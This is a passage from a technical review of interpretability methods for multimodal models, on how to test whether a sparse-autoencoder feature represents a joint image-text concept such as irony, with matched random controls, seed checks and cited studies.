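The storm feature is harder to rule out because removing it eliminates the contrast completely, since a model that cannot detect the storm treats the photo like the beach. A fall in the contrast therefore shows only that the feature contributes to the interaction, and it may not represent the combination. To rule out a feature that responds to a single modality, researchers need to check its activation on the four posts. A storm feature will be high for both storm posts, whatever the caption. They can also ask the edited model about the weather in the photo. It should still be able to answer if the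 edit removed only irony.

Another possible explanation is that the model responds to any mismatch between photo and caption. "Awful weather" above a sunny beach is also a mismatch, so a model that called every mismatch sarcastic would give that post a high score. The invented model does not, but some people might read the beach post as a joke, so human raters should check the intended labels. A better test set would also include captions that belong to another photo, such as "my new bicycle" above the storm.

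*PragMatch* has such captions, but they differ in style from the sarcastic ones. A classifier given only the captions sorted *PragMatch*'s sarcastic, literal and mismatched examples with 99.6% accuracy. In the four-post design, each caption appears with both photos, so any effect that depends on the caption alone cancels out.

### Random edits of equal size

A fair control has to disturb the model about as much as the concept edit does. Projecting out a random direction usually disturbs it too little. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, whereas a concept's direction may account for far more. Researchers can instead subtract a random vector of the same length as the part the concept edit removed. *Steering the Language Axis* similarly scales its random vectors to the length of the steering edit.

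Edits of equal length can have different effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in text-only models in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. In one test, they edited Llama's internal features to make it switch between "is" and "are", which worked for 175 of 304 inputs. They built a second version of each edit from the same features with slightly different activations. When they scaled the second version to the same total length as the first, 11 of the 175 switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they scaled it to change the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount, every decision stayed the same.

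On a set of 24 inputs about gender, matching the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement, ahead of output matching. For the irony test, it would be sensible to report random controls matched both ways. If the feature beats only one kind of control, the evidence that its direction is special is weak.

### The remaining checks

Even a feature that passes the contrast test could be narrower than its name, or an accident of the search. Each further check protects a different part of the claim:

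| Check | Claim to drop if it fails |
|---|---|
| The unedited contrast is clearly above zero | The model combines image and text on these posts |
| Removing the feature lowers the contrast more than comparable random edits do | This direction has a special role |
| The researchers fixed the name "irony" before the test | The result confirms the name |
| The effect holds for held-out posts on other subjects, such as a burnt dinner captioned "delicious" | The feature represents irony in general |
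| The effect holds for reworded captions, such as "glorious sunshine today" | The feature responds to meaning, not to words like "lovely" |
| The effect holds for new photos of storms and beaches | The result extends beyond the photos used in the search |
| Plain mismatches do not activate the feature | The feature represents irony and not mismatch |
| Autoencoders trained from other seeds contain a feature with the same effect | The feature belongs to the model and not to one run of the autoencoder |
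| The same procedure finds nothing comparable in an untrained model | The model learned the concept |
| Unrelated answers stay the same | The edit affects irony specifically |

Most failures narrow the claim without refuting it. A feature that works for storms but not for burnt dinners may still be a joint concept for sarcasm about the weather. But if the contrast is near zero before any edit, there is no interaction for the feature to explain.

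Rewording matters because small changes in wording can have large effects. In *PragMatch*, adding a few misleading words to mismatched captions cut LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on them from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%, even though the captions still did not match the images.

Many features fail the seed check. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of an image encoder and paired features from different autoencoders by their directions. Li then removed each feature and, separately, its partner. A pair passed if the two changes in the encoder's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with smaller autoencoder dictionaries. No pair passed when the partner came from an autoencoder with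 random directions.

Similar directions are not enough, because two features may activate on different parts of an image. Li found that a simple quantity predicts most of the outcomes:

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* measures how similar their activations are across image patches, and *r* is the ratio of their strengths. The rule predicts a pass when the value is at most 0.25. Two features with identical directions and strengths but *ρ* = 0.8 have a value of 0.4, so the rule predicts a failure. The rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

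If an irony feature fails this check, the model may still represent irony in a group of directions that each autoencoder divides differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found such groups in GPT-2. Researchers could then remove the whole group instead of the single feature.

An untrained model hasn't learned to recognize sarcasm, so its contrast will probably be small and arbitrary. It is therefore more useful to compare trained and untrained models by the share of the contrast that the best candidate removes, relative to random edits of the same model. If the search finds equally good candidates in untrained models, the search is flawed.

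### Tests on fused models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all of these checks on a joint concept in a fused model, though several have completed large parts of them for other concepts.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the most thorough test, in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They took sparse autoencoders for three language models and trained them further on the activations of the multimodal models built from those language models. They kept features that responded to images and whose directions had rotated a lot. They then chose the ones that activated more often on questions about spatial relations, such as "left of", and continued to do so when the question was a neutral "Describe how the items are arranged."

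The researchers removed a feature by projecting out its direction at three points in every layer, but only at text positions. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. General question-answering scores changed by at most 1.5 points, and accuracy on non-spatial statements also changed little. Removing random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

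When Batra and colleagues chose PaliGemma 2 features only by how often they activated on spatial questions, removing them caused a larger fall in spatial accuracy, 15.1 points. But the check on unrelated answers showed that general question answering fell by 25.9 points, so removing these features had damaged the model overall.

The averages cover only the eight to ten features with the largest effects in each model, chosen from hundreds of candidates or more, while the figure for random features appears to be an ordinary average. A fairer comparison would use the random features with the largest effects, chosen from an equally large set. This objection applies less to a separate experiment on harmful requests, which reports the average over all 1,061 candidates. Removing one feature reduced the rate of harmful answers by 9.7 points on average and changed general accuracy by 0.03 points.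 For a minority of candidates, though, removing the feature made the model's text break down instead of making the model refuse.

Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten spatial features from a version of PaliGemma 2 that had not yet gone through its final stage of training. Performance fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the finished model. This suggests that the finished model came to depend on these features during that stage, although the comparison is not an untrained-model control. The features are good candidates for shared concepts, but the results do not point to a joint concept, because "left of" has a meaning in a sentence and in a picture separately.

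*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the irony problem. It uses image–text pairs that are harmless separately but can be dangerous together. For example, with a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop, the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. Three fused models had to judge whether each combination was safe.

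In activation patching, copying the vector for the changed word from the safe run into the unsafe one could change the verdict in early layers. In later layers, only copying the vector at the final position had this effect. The switch came at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 19 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma 3. In those later layers, adding the average difference between the safe and unsafe versions of *other* pairs also shifted the verdict.

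That direction may represent the models' answer more than the danger. The amount of it at the final position predicted the models' own verdicts, including their mistakes, better than it predicted the correct verdicts, so it could be much like the "yes" direction in the invented example. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that random directions predicted the verdict much worse, but they do not describe a control that steers the models with random directions.

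Their pairs also include only two of the four combinations of image and question, so a model that treated "beyond" as dangerous in any context would pass the railing example. Adding a photo of a low railing around a flower bed, with both questions, would supply the other two.

Other work covers narrower parts of the problem:

- *GeoPID* (2026) amplified groups of directions in vision-language models, including a group meant to capture synergy. This lowered average accuracy by 0.27 points, while amplifying random directions raised it by 0.07. The synergy group did change far more answers than the random one, but it also had more directions (51 against 32), and the test did not link any of them to a nameable concept.
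- *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) steers models such as Gemma 3 with directions from pairs of images that differ in one concept. Because only the image varies, a joint concept would be hard to separate from a visual one.
- *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) projects out the direction between the average text vector and the average image vector while models work on text alone. It checks that the effect is specific to the direction, the task and the layer, but the direction marks a modality and not a concept.

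### Abnormal vectors, backups and unused concepts

Edits can give the model vectors that it would never produce itself. Suppose all the vectors it does produce lie on a circle of radius 1, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes, swapping coordinates in this way eventually produces such vectors. The paper also reports them for other common edits, including sparse-autoencoder reconstructions.

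The later layers may then respond in ways they never do on ordinary inputs. A common precaution is to check that edited vectors stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its edited vectors stayed within the normal range of direction and length.

Keeping edited vectors close to natural ones may not be enough to rule out misleading edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four text-only language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence, but some edits produced the expected answer by activating them. On a task about gender, two common measures of distance from natural vectors did worse than chance at identifying these misleading edits, because they were often closer to natural vectors than the genuine edits were.

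A better check was to run the model again with later neurons restricted to their normal ranges. If the edit stopped working, it had probably relied on abnormal activity. The check identified most misleading edits, but was less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits seemed to depend on individual neurons leaving their normal ranges. The figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised edit in Qwen2.5-7B, so the risk of a misleading edit is probably greatest when researchers search for an edit that works.

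Ablation can also make a concept look unimportant when the model relies on it, because other parts of the model compensate. Suppose two features both detect irony and the model uses whichever is larger. Removing either one changes nothing, although the model relies on the pair. Later layers can also write a removed direction back into the vectors, which is why Batra and colleagues projected it out at every layer. A weak ablation effect is therefore evidence that the model doesn't need that particular feature, but the model may still use irony in some other form.

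A concept can also be present in a model without affecting its answer. In *PragMatch*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a sarcastic caption a higher sarcasm score than a plain mismatch in 90% of comparisons, but it answered "no" so often that it classified both captions correctly for only 13.4% of images. If researchers removed an irony feature from such a model and recorded only its yes-or-no answers, they would see almost no effect, even if the score changed a great deal.
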